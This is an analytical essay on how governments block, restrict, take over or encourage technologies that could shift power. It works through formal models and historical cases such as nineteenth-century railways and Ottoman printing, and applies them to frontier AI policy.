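# How governments respond to technologies that could shift power

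## The claim, and four answers to it

A transformative technology is one that could greatly change an economy, a military balance or who holds political power. The railway and the atomic bomb were both transformative, and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may well be too. Governments have treated such technologies in very different ways. The U.S. Congress made information about atomic weapons and atomic power secret in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. In 1997 the White House, in *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, told governments to let private companies lead on the internet and to rely on the industry to regulate itself.

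The secrecy law fits a common belief about governments, but the internet policy does not. According to that belief, governments are conservative and fear anything that could take power from them, so they resist technologies that could shift power, and they resist more harshly when the developers work in secret. Either the claim about resistance or the claim about secrecy could be true without the other.

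Neither part of the claim is precise enough to test yet. "Conservative", "power" and "resist" each have several meanings, and anyone who switches between them can make almost any episode fit. For example, a ban or a government takeover could be read as a sign of fear, and a hands-off policy as a sign that officials have not noticed the threat yet.

### Inertia, resistance and kinds of threat

Conservatism can mean inertia, where officials keep applying existing rules and do nothing about a new technology, or active resistance, where a government tries to stop it. Acemoglu and Robinson (2002) describe both attitudes in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, which examines why some countries industrialised so much later than others. They quote the economic historian Joel Mokyr on the landowners who ran British politics before 1850, who did little for the industrial revolution but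 did not resist it. Japan's Tokugawa shoguns, by contrast, all but prohibited overseas trade, which Acemoglu and Robinson see as a "calculated conservatism" meant to prolong the regime. The two attitudes have nearly opposite effects, because a government that does nothing about an invention lets it spread unless an old law already forbids it.

"A threat to power" is just as ambiguous, because it doesn't specify whose power is threatened. It may be the power of the people in office. Acemoglu and Robinson use the term "political replacement effect" for cases where rulers refuse a useful innovation because adopting it makes them more likely to lose power. In this account, rulers fear losing office much more than losing income. If they were sure of staying in office, they could let a new industry grow and then tax it, even if their own estates lost value. But if they expect the new industrialists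 or workers to push them out, they don't expect to collect that tax, and nobody can credibly promise to compensate them afterwards.

Private actors can also threaten the state itself, whoever holds office. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, wrote about this threat in March 2026, after the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over limits that the company had set on military use of its models. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, he argues that the United States cannot tolerate an "independent power structure" that rests on AI and seeks independence from US control. He thinks there is also a good argument that elected leaders, not company executives, should decide how the military uses its tools, but that argument is about who has the right to decide, while his own is about who has armed force. During the same dispute, Sam Altman, head of the rival developer OpenAI, called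 for a debate on whether an elected government or unelected companies should have more power over advanced AI, according to The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry*.

The third possibility is an external threat, the danger that a foreign rival will defeat or dominate a state that falls behind. This often pushes a government towards adopting the technology, since refusing it makes the danger worse. But adopting it can also create a new danger. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020), a study of what makes a good or a technology matter to states in competition, recounts how Churchill had to decide whether the British navy should switch to oil-burning ships, weighing a better fleet against reliance on a fuel that others might cut off. A state can face several of these threats at once. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, Froman describes how the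 issue of AI and sovereignty became pressing in two capitals. In Washington the government was at odds with a private firm, while in New Delhi the worry was dependence on AI from abroad.

A threat to someone's livelihood is another separate case. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a single, general-purpose AI regulator because every group with something to lose would lobby it. One result might be a rule requiring a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with licensed work. A government would enforce such a rule, and it would slow the technology, but it would reflect the profession's fear rather than the state's.

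Finally, a technology can endanger the public without threatening anyone's power, as a contaminated drug can. But officials often use the same instruments and vocabulary for dangers to the public and threats to power. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes how the question of who may use frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time) is moving out of open politics and into the narrower language of national security. Outsiders will then struggle to tell whether officials want to keep a dangerous tool from criminals or a powerful one from competitors.

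### Four responses

A government can respond to a new technology in four broad ways. It can block the technology by forbidding it or preventing its use. It can restrict the technology, letting private builders carry on under taxes, licences or other limits. It can take the technology over, bringing it under state ownership or direction. Or it can encourage the technology by subsidising it, removing obstacles or deliberately staying out of the way.

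This list adapts one from *The political reception of innovations* (Frieden and Silve, 2022), which models a wealthy elite that controls taxes and regulation and faces an unexpected invention. The elite wants both a good return on the capital it already owns and tax revenue, and these aims can conflict. If the invention raises the return on that capital, the elite taxes it lightly or even subsidises it. If the invention lowers the return, the elite taxes it more heavily than it would for revenue alone, and a high enough tax amounts to a ban. If taking over inventions cost nothing, the elite would take over all of them. Five other features of the invention shape the choice: how easily others can copy it, how much of the economy it affects, whether it can move abroad, whether its users can hide it, and how much money it takes to start.

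Frieden and Silve illustrate the extremes with railways. The Chinese imperial government had a demonstration line in Beijing torn up in 1865, and a viceroy ordered a ten-mile line near Shanghai dismantled within a year of its opening. Railways would have carried foreign goods into the markets from which the Chinese elite made its living. Argentina's landowners needed to get wheat and beef to the coast, so its government welcomed railways from 1857 and sometimes subsidised them. Private finance and canals illustrate the other two responses. Developing countries tightly limited private finance for most of the twentieth century, and loosened those limits as trade and capital flows grew. Egypt and Panama at first left their canals to foreign owners, then took them over once they could run the canals themselves.

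The responses can overlap. In the model, a takeover is worthwhile for the elite only if they can keep private competitors out, so state ownership tends to come with a ban on them. A private inventor might reasonably call that blocking, but a takeover differs from blocking because someone in the country still builds and uses the technology.

There is also no sharp line between restriction and takeover. *Soft nationalization*, an essay on the US government and the AI companies, uses the term for the many policy levers that can give a government control over a private industry without full ownership. These include contracts, access rules, security orders and oversight. Any one of them may be an ordinary restriction, but together they amount to a takeover once officials, rather than the company, decide what the technology is for.

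Encouragement can look like neglect. In its 1997 internet policy, the White House explained why it wanted to stay out, which shows that staying out was a choice. One of its reasons was to head off restrictions by other governments.

### Secrecy and motive

Developer secrecy means that the builders of a technology withhold what it can do, what went wrong or how they guard it. It differs from both the secrecy of 1946, which the state imposed, and ordinary business confidentiality. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports on an index that scores AI companies on how much they disclose. The whole industry scored badly on disclosing training data, the computing power used in training, how people use the models, and the effects on society. A company may withhold its training data because competitors want it, and officials might react quite differently to that than to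 a hidden accident.

*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) describes the kind of secrecy that bears most directly on power. Cotra imagines a company that is a few months ahead of its competitors when AI begins to speed up AI research. The company's lead grows, it keeps its best system to itself instead of selling it, and it may then be able to develop weapons that endanger even the US military. A government that took this scenario seriously would have reason to treat secrecy itself as a threat.

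Frieden and Silve's model also gives a reason to expect the opposite of what the common belief predicts, because in it blocking works better when an invention is harder to hide. The model is about hiding production and use from inspectors and tax collectors, which is not quite what AI companies do. A company can keep its results secret while its data centre is in plain view. Still, secrecy might provoke a government or leave it with nothing to act on, and we need evidence on which happens more often.

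Motive is harder to establish than any of this, because governments rarely admit that they fear losing power. Francis I of Austria did when he refused to allow a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". The finance minister of Nicholas I of Russia turned down railway lines because they would encourage "frequent and useless travel" and feed the restless spirit of the age. Acemoglu and Robinson take both remarks from historians of the period.

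Officials today usually speak of safety and security, and they would do so whether they feared for the public or for themselves. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute complains in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control in the name of safety, security, jobs and so on. If he is right that the argument never changes, it is very weak evidence of motive, whether a sceptic cites it to show a grab for power or an official cites it to show good faith.

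A government's conduct is better evidence of its motives. If it mainly fears harm to the public, we would expect its measures to follow accidents and new findings about risk, to bind its own agencies as well as private firms, and to ease when developers fix the problem. If it mainly fears for its power, we would expect it to act when a challenger gains ground, exempt itself, and stay strict with independent developers even when their technology is safe.

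The technologies a government allows can also help explain why it blocks others. In the early nineteenth century, the Prussian state favoured industry with military uses but was suspicious of railways. A general dislike of novelty would not produce this pattern. Comparing countries can also help rule out explanations. Trains were presumably no more dangerous to passengers in China than in Argentina, so physical danger poorly explains why only China tore up its tracks.

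None of these signs is decisive alone. A government may keep a dangerous technology to itself because its officials believe the technology is safer when fewer people control it, and to outsiders this looks much like a wish for power.

### What each view predicts

There are four competing accounts of how governments respond to technologies that could shift power. The first is that rulers block them. Acemoglu and Robinson make a narrower claim than the popular one, because they expect blocking only from rulers who hold power but could lose it. Very secure rulers have little to fear from an innovation, and rulers who face strong competition for office risk being replaced if they refuse one.

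Others expect states to take control of technologies they fear. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a paper on AI models that anyone can download, gives the most sweeping version of this view. It states that governments have taken authority, for national security purposes, over every dual-use technology (one with both civilian and military uses) that changes the balance of state power, regardless of who invented it or what the inventors intended.

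A third view is that governments respond to danger and distrust. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) finds that public alarm about new technologies has historically led to demands for intervention, and concludes that companies need to be transparent to keep the public's trust.

The fourth view is that governments are too slow or too divided to resist much. In 1997, the White House expected internet rules to be out of date by the time anyone enacted them. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, has the same worry about AI but draws the opposite lesson. Barnett wants governments to act soon, because they may lose the ability to restrain AI as hardware spreads and methods improve.

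The table lists what to expect under each view. The entries on secrecy are partly inference. For instance, Acemoglu and Robinson's model has no developers who hide anything, so the secrecy entry in their row only extends the model's logic.

| View | Which technologies governments resist | What foreign competition does | What developer secrecy does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers block | Those that make the people in office easier to replace, above all where their hold on power is only partly secure | Weakens resistance, because a backward country is open to defeat | Little in itself; it counts if it hides help for the rulers' challengers, and it can make blocking harder |
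| States take over | None as such; governments resist private or foreign control of technologies with military weight | Strengthens the state's grip and speeds up development | Leads to demands for access; the state then imposes secrecy of its own against foreigners |
| Governments answer danger and distrust | Those that cause visible harm or public alarm, whether or not they threaten anyone's power | Changes the danger little, but gives developers an argument for lighter rules | Hardens the response, especially after a hidden accident comes to light; openness softens it |
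| Governments are too slow | Few, and late; mostly those that an existing law or agency already covers | Adds to the delay, as each government waits for the others | Delays the response further, because officials do not know what there is to regulate |

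## The view that rulers block technologies which could cost them power

The political replacement effect competes with an older view, that societies reject useful technologies because people who make their living from the old technology stop the new one. Joel Mokyr's history of invention, *The Lever of Riches* (1990), emphasises the skilled artisans who fought new machines. The best known are the Luddites, weavers who had lost their work to mechanisation. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue against the older view in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*. The Luddites failed, and Acemoglu and Robinson find relatively few cases where people in their position stopped a major economic change.

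On this view, people who will lose income but have no power cannot stop a technology, and people who are sure of keeping power can tax it instead of blocking it. The remaining possible opponents are people who have power and expect to lose it because of the technology.

In a small model in the paper, a monopolist also runs the government, and a rival arrives with a better technology. The monopolist can pay to keep the rival out, or let the rival in and tax its sales. If the monopolist is certain to stay in office either way, and the new technology is enough of an improvement, the tax brings in more than the monopoly did, so the monopolist doesn't block the rival. With an improvement that large, blocking can be worthwhile only if there is some risk of losing office.

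### A ruler's choice, step by step

Acemoglu and Robinson's 2002 model, published in revised form in 2006, has one ruler and many citizens. In each period, the ruler can adopt or refuse an innovation that costs nothing to introduce and would multiply output by α (α = 1.1 means a 10% gain). The cost to the country of replacing the ruler is then set at random, and it can be negative if the ruler is bad enough at the job. The citizens see this cost and either keep the ruler or bring in a new one. A new ruler always adopts the innovation, because higher output means more tax and the citizens can't replace the ruler again that period.

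The incumbency advantage is the average cost of replacing the ruler, which is μ if the ruler has adopted the innovation and γμ if the ruler has refused it. γ is at least 1 because change unsettles a country and reduces the ruler's advantages. The actual cost is equally likely to fall anywhere within half a unit of the average.

After an adoption, citizens replace the ruler only when the cost turns out negative, so the ruler survives with probability 1/2 + μ. After a refusal, replacing the ruler would also bring them the innovation. The ruler then survives only if the cost is at least as large as the gain they are missing, α − 1, which happens with probability 1/2 + γμ − (α − 1). Since adoption makes holding office worth α times as much, the ruler adopts when

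α · P[1/2 + μ] ≥ P[1/2 + γμ − (α − 1)]

Here P keeps each probability between 0 and 1. The table shows the results for a country where refusing doubles the incumbency advantage (γ = 2).

| Gain in output | μ | Value of adopting | Value of refusing | Ruler's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.55 | 0.40 | Adopts |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.80 | Refuses |
| 10% | 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.00 | Adopts |
| 15% | 0.2 | 0.805 | 0.75 | Adopts |
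| 30% | 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.60 | Adopts |

The first three rows show why only partly secure rulers block. At μ = 0, citizens lose nothing on average by replacing the ruler, and a ruler who refuses the 10% gain cuts the chance of survival from 50% to 40%. At μ = 0.5, the ruler survives whatever happens, so accepts the gain for the extra tax. Between these extremes, refusing can substantially improve the ruler's chance of survival, and with these numbers rulers refuse a 10% gain when μ is between about 0.17 and 0.41.

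The size of the gain also matters. The ruler at μ = 0.2 adopts the innovation once the gain reaches just under 12%. The threshold is this low partly because citizens know the innovation would make them richer, which gives them a reason to rebel if the ruler refuses it. If they didn't know, the same ruler would refuse gains of up to about 29%.

So far the ruler's only income is a tax that grows with output. Acemoglu and Robinson add rents from office, benefits of ruling that don't grow with technology, such as income from land that serfs work. In the fourth row of the table, a 15% gain lowers the ruler's chance of survival from 75% to 70%. The extra tax makes up for that, but the rents stay the same and the ruler is less likely to keep them. If the ruler values income next period at 90% of income now, rents of more than about one and a half times tax revenue are enough to make the ruler block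 the technology. Better-educated workers make blocking less likely because they raise what industry yields relative to the rents.

Rents also explain how stagnation can end in the model. Even in a country whose rulers block innovation, some rulers lose power and their successors innovate. Output grows slowly until the rents are small relative to it, and rulers then stop blocking, though this may take a very long time.

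### What follows for very large gains

The value of refusing is a probability, so it is at most 1. The ruler therefore adopts whenever the value of adopting is at least 1, that is, when α(1/2 + μ) ≥ 1, however much the innovation erodes the incumbency advantage. At μ = 0.2, an innovation meets this condition if it raises output by at least 43%. Rulers in the basic model always adopt an innovation that doubles output.

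If a transformative technology is one that makes a country much richer, the basic model predicts that rulers will adopt it despite the political risk. It predicts that they will block only modest improvements that are politically risky. This is close to the opposite of the popular belief about governments.

This result can fail in at least three ways. The gain may come in small steps, each of which puts the ruler at risk again. The ruler at μ = 0.2 and γ = 2 would accept a 46% gain that arrived all at once but would refuse every 10% gain offered, although four of them compound to about 46%. This is a serious qualification, because railways are mostly built one line at a time and factories are mostly licensed one at a time. The result can also fail when the ruler collects large rents, because these don't grow with output.

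The third way round matters most for technologies that shift power. In the basic model μ is never negative, so a ruler who adopts always has at least an even chance of surviving. That assumption seems reasonable for a cotton mill, but another technology might leave the ruler with only a one-in-ten chance. Even a fivefold gain in output would then be worth less to the ruler than a safe hold on the present economy. The theory's prediction for a transformative technology therefore depends on whether it mainly makes the country richer or mainly makes the government easier to remove.

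### Railways and factories

Acemoglu and Robinson test their argument mainly on nineteenth-century Europe. In 1850 the United States had 14,518 km of railway track, Britain had 9,797 and Germany had 5,856. The Habsburg empire had 1,357 km, and Russia, by far the largest of these countries, had 501.

The Habsburg court had distrusted factories since the 1790s, when high officials came to believe that an industrial working class would carry the ideas of the French Revolution. They opposed large enterprises and wanted to keep the population on the land. In Russia, the failed Decembrist coup of 1825 left the government with similar fears. It expected factories to concentrate rebellious workers in the cities, railways to let them travel, and schools to turn people against the monarchy. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, both aristocracies also had a lot to lose, because they drew large rents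 from a nearly feudal countryside and a new regime could easily seize their land.

Russia's rulers had reason to fear industrialization. The government turned to building railways and freeing the serfs after its defeat in the Crimean War showed how vulnerable a backward country was. Industry and its workforce then grew quickly, and workers' strikes in 1902 and 1903 helped lead to the revolution of 1905.

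Britain's landowners were much safer. They conceded the vote in stages, and the House of Lords protected their interests until after 1906. American politicians were the least secure. In 1828, 56% of adult white men voted in the presidential election. Federal and state governments also subsidised railways heavily. As in the model, the secure elite and the insecure politicians both let industry grow, while the half-secure monarchies resisted it.

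The British case carries extra weight because it is meant to separate the fear of losing power from the fear of losing income. Industry would eventually make landowners poorer, but they didn't resist it, so, the argument goes, income can't have been what mattered. The timing weakens this argument. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that land rents and prices in Britain rose during the first half of the nineteenth century and fell only from the 1870s onward. Landowners were therefore doing well out of the industrial revolution in the decades when they might still have stopped it. Many of them also had money in trade.

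Germany fits this view less well. The 2000 paper lists the Junkers, Germany's landed aristocracy, among the elites that did not try to block industry. The 2002 paper reports that they did try until about 1850, and that they opposed factories in the east because they feared socialism. They became secure only after the revolutions of 1848, when they formed an alliance with the industrialists. Yet by 1850, before that alliance existed, Germany had built more than four times as much railway as the Habsburg empire, possibly because it was still a federation of separate states and no single ruler could refuse railways for all of them.

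It's also unclear how much damage the blocking did. Acemoglu and Robinson note that Russia and Austria-Hungary industrialised rapidly once their rulers changed course, which suggests that policy had been holding them back. But they also include the economic historian Paul Bairoch's estimates of industrial output per head (Britain in 1900 = 100). Austria-Hungary stood at 11 in 1860 and Germany at 15. By 1913, after the Habsburg government had promoted industry for half a century, Austria-Hungary had reached 32 and Germany 85. Most of the gap between them therefore opened after the blocking had stopped. Bad policy may have had lasting effects, for example through poor schooling, but it can't be the only cause.

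My greatest doubt would attach to any reading of μ that comes after the fact, and the Ottoman and Chinese empires show why.

Elites in the Ottoman Empire and China seem to have been firmly in control, yet they resisted change, which appears to contradict the theory. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that these rulers were less secure than they looked. Rivals deposed and beheaded many sultans, and China's Manchu dynasty had come to power as foreign conquerors and faced constant unrest. This explanation may well be right, but if historians already know what a regime did when they judge how secure it was, the theory can explain almost any outcome. A fair test would be to rate each regime's security before looking at its record on railways.

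### Guns and the printing press

Reform did endanger Sultan Selim III. He issued military and fiscal reforms in 1792 and 1793, and in 1807 the judges, big landholders and janissaries (the empire's standing infantry), who all stood to lose from the reforms, joined forces and deposed him. These groups already shared power with the sultan, whereas the rulers in Vienna and St Petersburg feared new classes.

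In *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010) try to explain why the Ottomans took up firearms within a few decades of encountering them in the 1380s but did not sanction printing in Arabic characters until the 1720s. General conservatism can't account for both. In their model, the ruler wants revenue and depends on partners who persuade or force the public to pay. A new technology can change both the size of the economy and the share of it that the ruler collects.

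Guns helped the sultan win territory and made soldiers more effective at collecting taxes, which was a large part of their work. Printing would have enlarged the economy but weakened the religious scholars, who assured the public that the sultan had a right to tax. Their authority depended on teaching by word of mouth, and cheap books would have let people learn without them.

The model also allows for partial restrictions, whereas Acemoglu and Robinson give the ruler only a yes-or-no choice. Revenue is proportional to θ·e^(kθ), where θ measures how productively the country uses the technology (θ = 1 means not at all) and k measures how its use affects the ruler's ability to collect revenue. If k is negative, revenue peaks at θ = −1/k. At k = −0.5, the ruler allows use of the technology up to the point where output doubles and forbids any further use. At k = −1 or below, the ruler bans the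 technology outright.

This view fits some odd details of Ottoman policy. Jewish immigrants had a press in Istanbul by 1493 and Armenians had one in the 1560s, on condition that they did not print in Arabic characters. Coşgel and colleagues note that officials could enforce a rule about typefaces more easily than a list of forbidden titles. In Europe, universities had broken the Church's monopoly on making books long before Gutenberg, and kings relied less on the Church than before, so they had less to lose from printing. The Ottomans loosened their rule once the scholars had lost much of their standing and local notables had become an alternative source of support.

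The Ottoman ban on printing may never have existed. Historians used to cite edicts of 1485 and 1515, the second of which supposedly threatened printers with death, but nobody has produced either text. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traces the story to a rumour from early modern Europe that Ottoman writers picked up in the nineteenth century and historians made respectable in the twentieth. Istanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)* calls the claims about both edicts unfounded and notes that printed works in Arabic script came from Europe for sale from very early on.

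Coşgel and colleagues acknowledge these doubts but still infer a severe restriction. Their main evidence is a promise, in the decree that allowed İbrahim Müteferrika to open a press, that printing would be "unveiled like a bride and will not again be hidden". The phrase suggests an earlier ban, but such flowery language is weak evidence for a prohibition of more than two centuries. Sabev (2019) describes the press as a private undertaking that the authorities supported but did not initiate, which is compatible with earlier sultans having simply taken no interest in printing.

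The slow growth of printing after the decree also suggests that something other than the sultan was holding it back. Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* notes that the decree listed as many as ten benefits of printing and predicted that books would become numerous. Only 33 appeared in the rest of the century. This doesn't prove that readers were uninterested, because the decree covered only selected printers and religious subjects were excluded until 1802. Still, if weak demand explains much of the delay, less of it can be attributed to the sultan blocking printing.

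Schwartz's more basic objection, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), is that scholars who ask why the Ottomans did not print are still assuming that print would have revolutionised their society. The same caution applies to any list of technologies that rulers supposedly blocked, because we tend to notice a missing technology only where we already expect it to have spread.

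### The case for economic losers

China's railways are a harder case for the theory, because there are several good explanations for why they came so late. Frieden and Silve point to an elite that wanted to keep foreign goods out of its markets, while Acemoglu and Robinson point to rulers who cared above all about staying in control. In *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2006) offer a third explanation, describing how junk owners, and officials who profited from shipping the rice tribute by canal, campaigned against the railways. Opponents blew up bridges, and permits were hard to get.

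For comparison, they look at Spain and Portugal, which were about as autocratic as China for much of the period but, by their account, had no navigable rivers and so no shipping interest to protect. Both governments gave railway builders special privileges. By the end of the century, China had 829 km of railway, Portugal had almost three times as much, and Spain had thirteen times as much. Belgium, which had plenty of canals but was much more democratic, also built railways quickly. This is good evidence that autocracy alone does not stop railways, but weaker evidence against the political replacement effect, because that effect depends on how secure a ruler is, which an autocracy score does not measure.

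Comin and Hobijn's statistical test is more informative. Lobbying leaves few records, so they look for its effects. They reason that producers of an old technology will pay politicians for protection only if it would keep them in business, which requires the new technology to be close enough to the old one. The telephone was close to the telegraph, cutting the time for typical tasks by less than a factor of three. The Bessemer process was much further ahead of the older way of making steel, producing five tons in half an hour when the older method took two weeks to make fifty pounds. If lobbying matters, political institutions that make protection cheap to buy should slow the spread of the telephone more than that of Bessemer steel.

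Their data cover 20 technologies in 23 industrial countries over about two centuries. They measure four features of each country's politics: how democratic it is, whether the military governs, how effective the courts are, and how freely the legislature can act. They also allow for income, schooling, electricity production and the normal pace at which each technology spreads. As predicted, democracy and effective courts sped up the spread of technologies with a close predecessor more than they sped up the spread of others, while military rule and a legislature that could act freely slowed it more. The results were much the same when they counted only predecessors with large fixed production costs, whose makers would therefore have had more profit to spend on lobbying. The published version, *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2009), reports the same main finding.

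The comparison between technologies makes this persuasive. Poverty or a conservative culture might slow every technology in a country, but it's hard to see why either would especially slow those competing with a close predecessor. The results also count against the idea that rulers mainly fear for their power. Newspapers and the telegraph are in the group without a close predecessor, and an insecure ruler should have worried about them at least as much as about a new kind of cotton spindle.

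However, the study has no direct data on lobbying. Its score for the courts comes from the early 1980s, although the technologies go back two centuries. The countries are mostly today's rich democracies, so the test provides little evidence about regimes like Nicholas I's Russia, where the political replacement effect should be strongest.

The two theories also conflict less than they seem to. Acemoglu and Robinson object that economic losers rarely stop a major change, but Comin and Hobijn claim only that losers delay it. Under Japan's military government of 1932 to 1945, for example, domestic producers obtained limits on foreign investment in telecommunications. Japan had just caught up with France in telephones per person, but it then fell behind again until 1960. Both theories also assume that nobody can enforce a promise to compensate the losers. In principle, the makers of the new technology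 could pay the old producers to stop lobbying, and a new regime could pay the old rulers to give up power.

Calestous Juma, a scholar of innovation policy, defined the losses more broadly. He argued in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016) that people resist new technologies when they expect to lose income, their identity or their way of life. In *Nobel Lecture* (2025), Acemoglu treats resistance to technology as one part of a larger framework, in which powerful groups also influence which technologies a society develops. On that view, a ruler may shape technology without ever banning any. Acemoglu applies the framework to both nineteenth-century industry and AI.

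The two formal theories agree about very productive technologies. In Comin and Hobijn's model, a sufficiently superior technology spreads under any institutions, because customers prefer it even after regulation makes it more expensive. People who stand to lose economically can delay a somewhat better telephone, but they should struggle to delay a technology that transforms the economy. A ruler might still try to block such a technology if adopting it would probably mean losing office.

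## The view that states take over powerful technologies

The basic blocking model has only one country, so a ruler who blocks a technology loses some tax revenue and annoys the citizens but faces no foreign threat. Real rulers have foreign rivals, and if a rival adopts a technology they refuse, they may lose office to an invader instead of to their own people. Acemoglu and Robinson extend the model to include this danger, and their extension gives the simplest argument that a technology that could shift power is too valuable to forbid.

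### What a foreign rival changes

In the extended model, the ruler learns that another country may invade in the next period. A successful invasion removes the ruler for good. Its success depends on chance, on the rival's technology and on the home country's output, so adopting the innovation also makes the country harder to defeat. Two numbers describe the threat: δ is the rival's level of technology relative to the home country's, and φ is how dangerous the rival is at a given level. The chance of avoiding invasion is P[1/φδ] after a refusal and P[α/φδ] after an adoption. Multiplying each side of the earlier condition by the matching chance gives the new rule. The ruler adopts when

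α · A · P[α/φδ] ≥ R · P[1/φδ]

Here A is the ruler's chance of surviving at home after adopting the technology, and R is the chance after refusing it. Both are the same as in the basic model.

In the earlier example, with μ = 0.2, γ = 2, a gain of 10% and no foreign threat, refusing was worth 0.80 to the ruler and adopting was worth 0.77. If there is a foreign threat and φδ = 1.25, the ruler has an 80% chance of avoiding invasion after refusing and an 88% chance after adopting. Refusing is then worth 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 and adopting is worth 0.77 × 0.88, or about 0.68, so the ruler adopts.

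A small risk of invasion is enough to make this ruler adopt the technology. The switch comes at a φδ of about 1.04, where refusing brings a 4% chance of invasion and adopting brings none. Once φδ is greater than α, even adopting leaves some risk, and a stronger rival adds no further reason to adopt because it lowers the value of adopting and the value of refusing in the same proportion. A foreign threat therefore makes blocking less likely, but a ruler with enough to fear at home will still block. For example, if refusing multiplied the incumbency advantage by 2.5 instead of 2, this ruler would refuse the 10% gain however strong the rival was.

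The model also treats output as military strength. This assumption probably understates the pressure when the technology is itself a weapon, because a country can't make up for lacking the weapon by being slightly richer.

Russia's turn to railways and industry after its defeat in the Crimean War is the standard example. Defeat is a plausible cause, but other things changed at the same time. Acemoglu and Robinson think the defeat also made the monarchy less secure at home, which in their model can end a government's blocking of new technology even without foreign pressure. Russia also got a new tsar in 1855, when Nicholas I, whose government had distrusted railways, died.

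Japan is a better example because its policy changed before its government did. Britain had beaten China in the Opium War by 1842, and an American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853. Japan had begun its drive to industrialise before the Tokugawa regime fell in 1868. The historian Philip Curtin, whom Acemoglu and Robinson quote, thought that either side in the fighting would probably have pursued similar policies.

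The new government also took care to keep industry from producing challengers. It took away the powers of the great lords, who had kept their own armies. It left much of industry to a few wealthy families, the zaibatsu, who worked closely with officials. Its constitution, based on Prussia's, looked representative but reserved the upper house largely for the ruling elite. In the model's terms, Japan's rulers took the gain in output and pushed γ down towards 1. The takeover view expects a threatened state to act this way, rather than refuse a technology or let it develop freely.

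Foreign threats don't always have this result. After losing the Opium War, China promoted modern enterprises to strengthen the country, yet its officials were still tearing up railways more than twenty years later. Foreign merchants had built those lines, so officials may have seen them as part of the threat. Sultan Selim III began his reforms partly to strengthen the Ottoman army against foreign enemies, but the reforms led to his overthrow.

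The extension includes only a ruler who adopts or refuses a technology, and no private builders. It can therefore explain why a state would want a powerful technology, but not why the state would want to own or direct it.

### Six features that decide between takeover and taxation

Frieden and Silve model that choice. The elite first decides whether to run the innovation itself and whom else to let in. Imitators then copy the innovation if they can, the elite sets the tax, and production follows.

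An elite that leaves the innovation in private hands wants as many producers as possible, because competition reduces their profits and leaves more to collect in taxes. An elite that has taken over the innovation earns more by taxing many competitors than by producing if it can keep nearly all of the tax revenue. But if it has to spend most of that revenue on roads, schools and other public goods, it does better by shutting out competitors and keeping the monopoly profits.

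The table shows how six features of an innovation affect the choice. Frieden and Silve do not discuss the three technologies on the right, so those entries are only a rough application of their model.

| Feature | Effect on the elite's choice | Enriched uranium | A gene-editing method | A frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of copying | The elite can take over only what it can run, and a monopoly fails if everyone can copy | Hard, but possible for a state with money and engineers | Easy for a trained biologist after publication | Hard to train; easy to copy for anyone who has the model's files |
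| Fit with the elite's assets | A good fit favours encouragement or takeover; a poor fit favours heavy taxes or a ban | Little effect on most existing capital | Helps some drug and seed companies, threatens others | Raises the return on much capital, threatens some firms |
| Breadth | Magnifies the effect of fit | Narrow: weapons and power | Medicine, farming, research | Very broad |
| Dependence on place | Immobile things are easy to tax; mobile ones are more tempting to take over | Plants stay put | Researchers and methods move easily | Data centres stay put; staff and files can move |
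| Ease of hiding | Weakens taxes and bans | Large plants are hard to hide | An ordinary laboratory is enough | Large training runs are hard to hide; use is easier |
| Fixed costs | High costs mean few competitors and large profits, which favours takeover | Very high | Low | Very high |

The claim that governments take over every dual-use technology that shifts the balance of power may be too sweeping. Enriched uranium is a good candidate for takeover because a state can build the plants, few private firms could, and the plants are hard to move or hide. A gene-editing method is a poor candidate because a government couldn't keep other laboratories from using it, even if the ease with which it spreads made the government want to own it. A ban would also be hard to enforce. Officials would do better to encourage the method and regulate the resulting drugs and crops, which are easier to see.

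A frontier model is easier to control while a company is training it, as uranium is, than after its files have spread outside the company, when it is more like the gene-editing method. A state that wants control therefore has a reason to act before release and to care about who guards the files.

Whether the state could run the technology also matters. Frieden and Silve note that developing countries often let others work their mines and oil wells at first, then nationalised them after learning to operate them. By the same logic, AI companies might stay private only as long as governments can't replace the people who run them.

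However, the model has a large gap because it leaves out how an innovation affects political power. Frieden and Silve add that it does not cover changes in the technology of conflict well. For example, the uranium column shows a weak fit with existing capital, but a state may badly want uranium to build a bomb.

They expect that adding political power would sharpen the conflict. Innovators who grow rich can buy influence or even set up a new regime, so an elite may prefer to keep them poor, even at some loss to itself. That would make both blocking and takeover more attractive than taxation, which leaves innovators with part of the money.

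### Technologies that strengthen the ruler

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that adopting an innovation never makes a ruler harder to replace (γ is at least 1). That assumption may be false for surveillance technology. If adoption raises the incumbency advantage, γ is below 1, and the ruler gains from adopting even when output doesn't rise.

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition had this effect in China. They combined news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts and the software releases of 7,837 companies.

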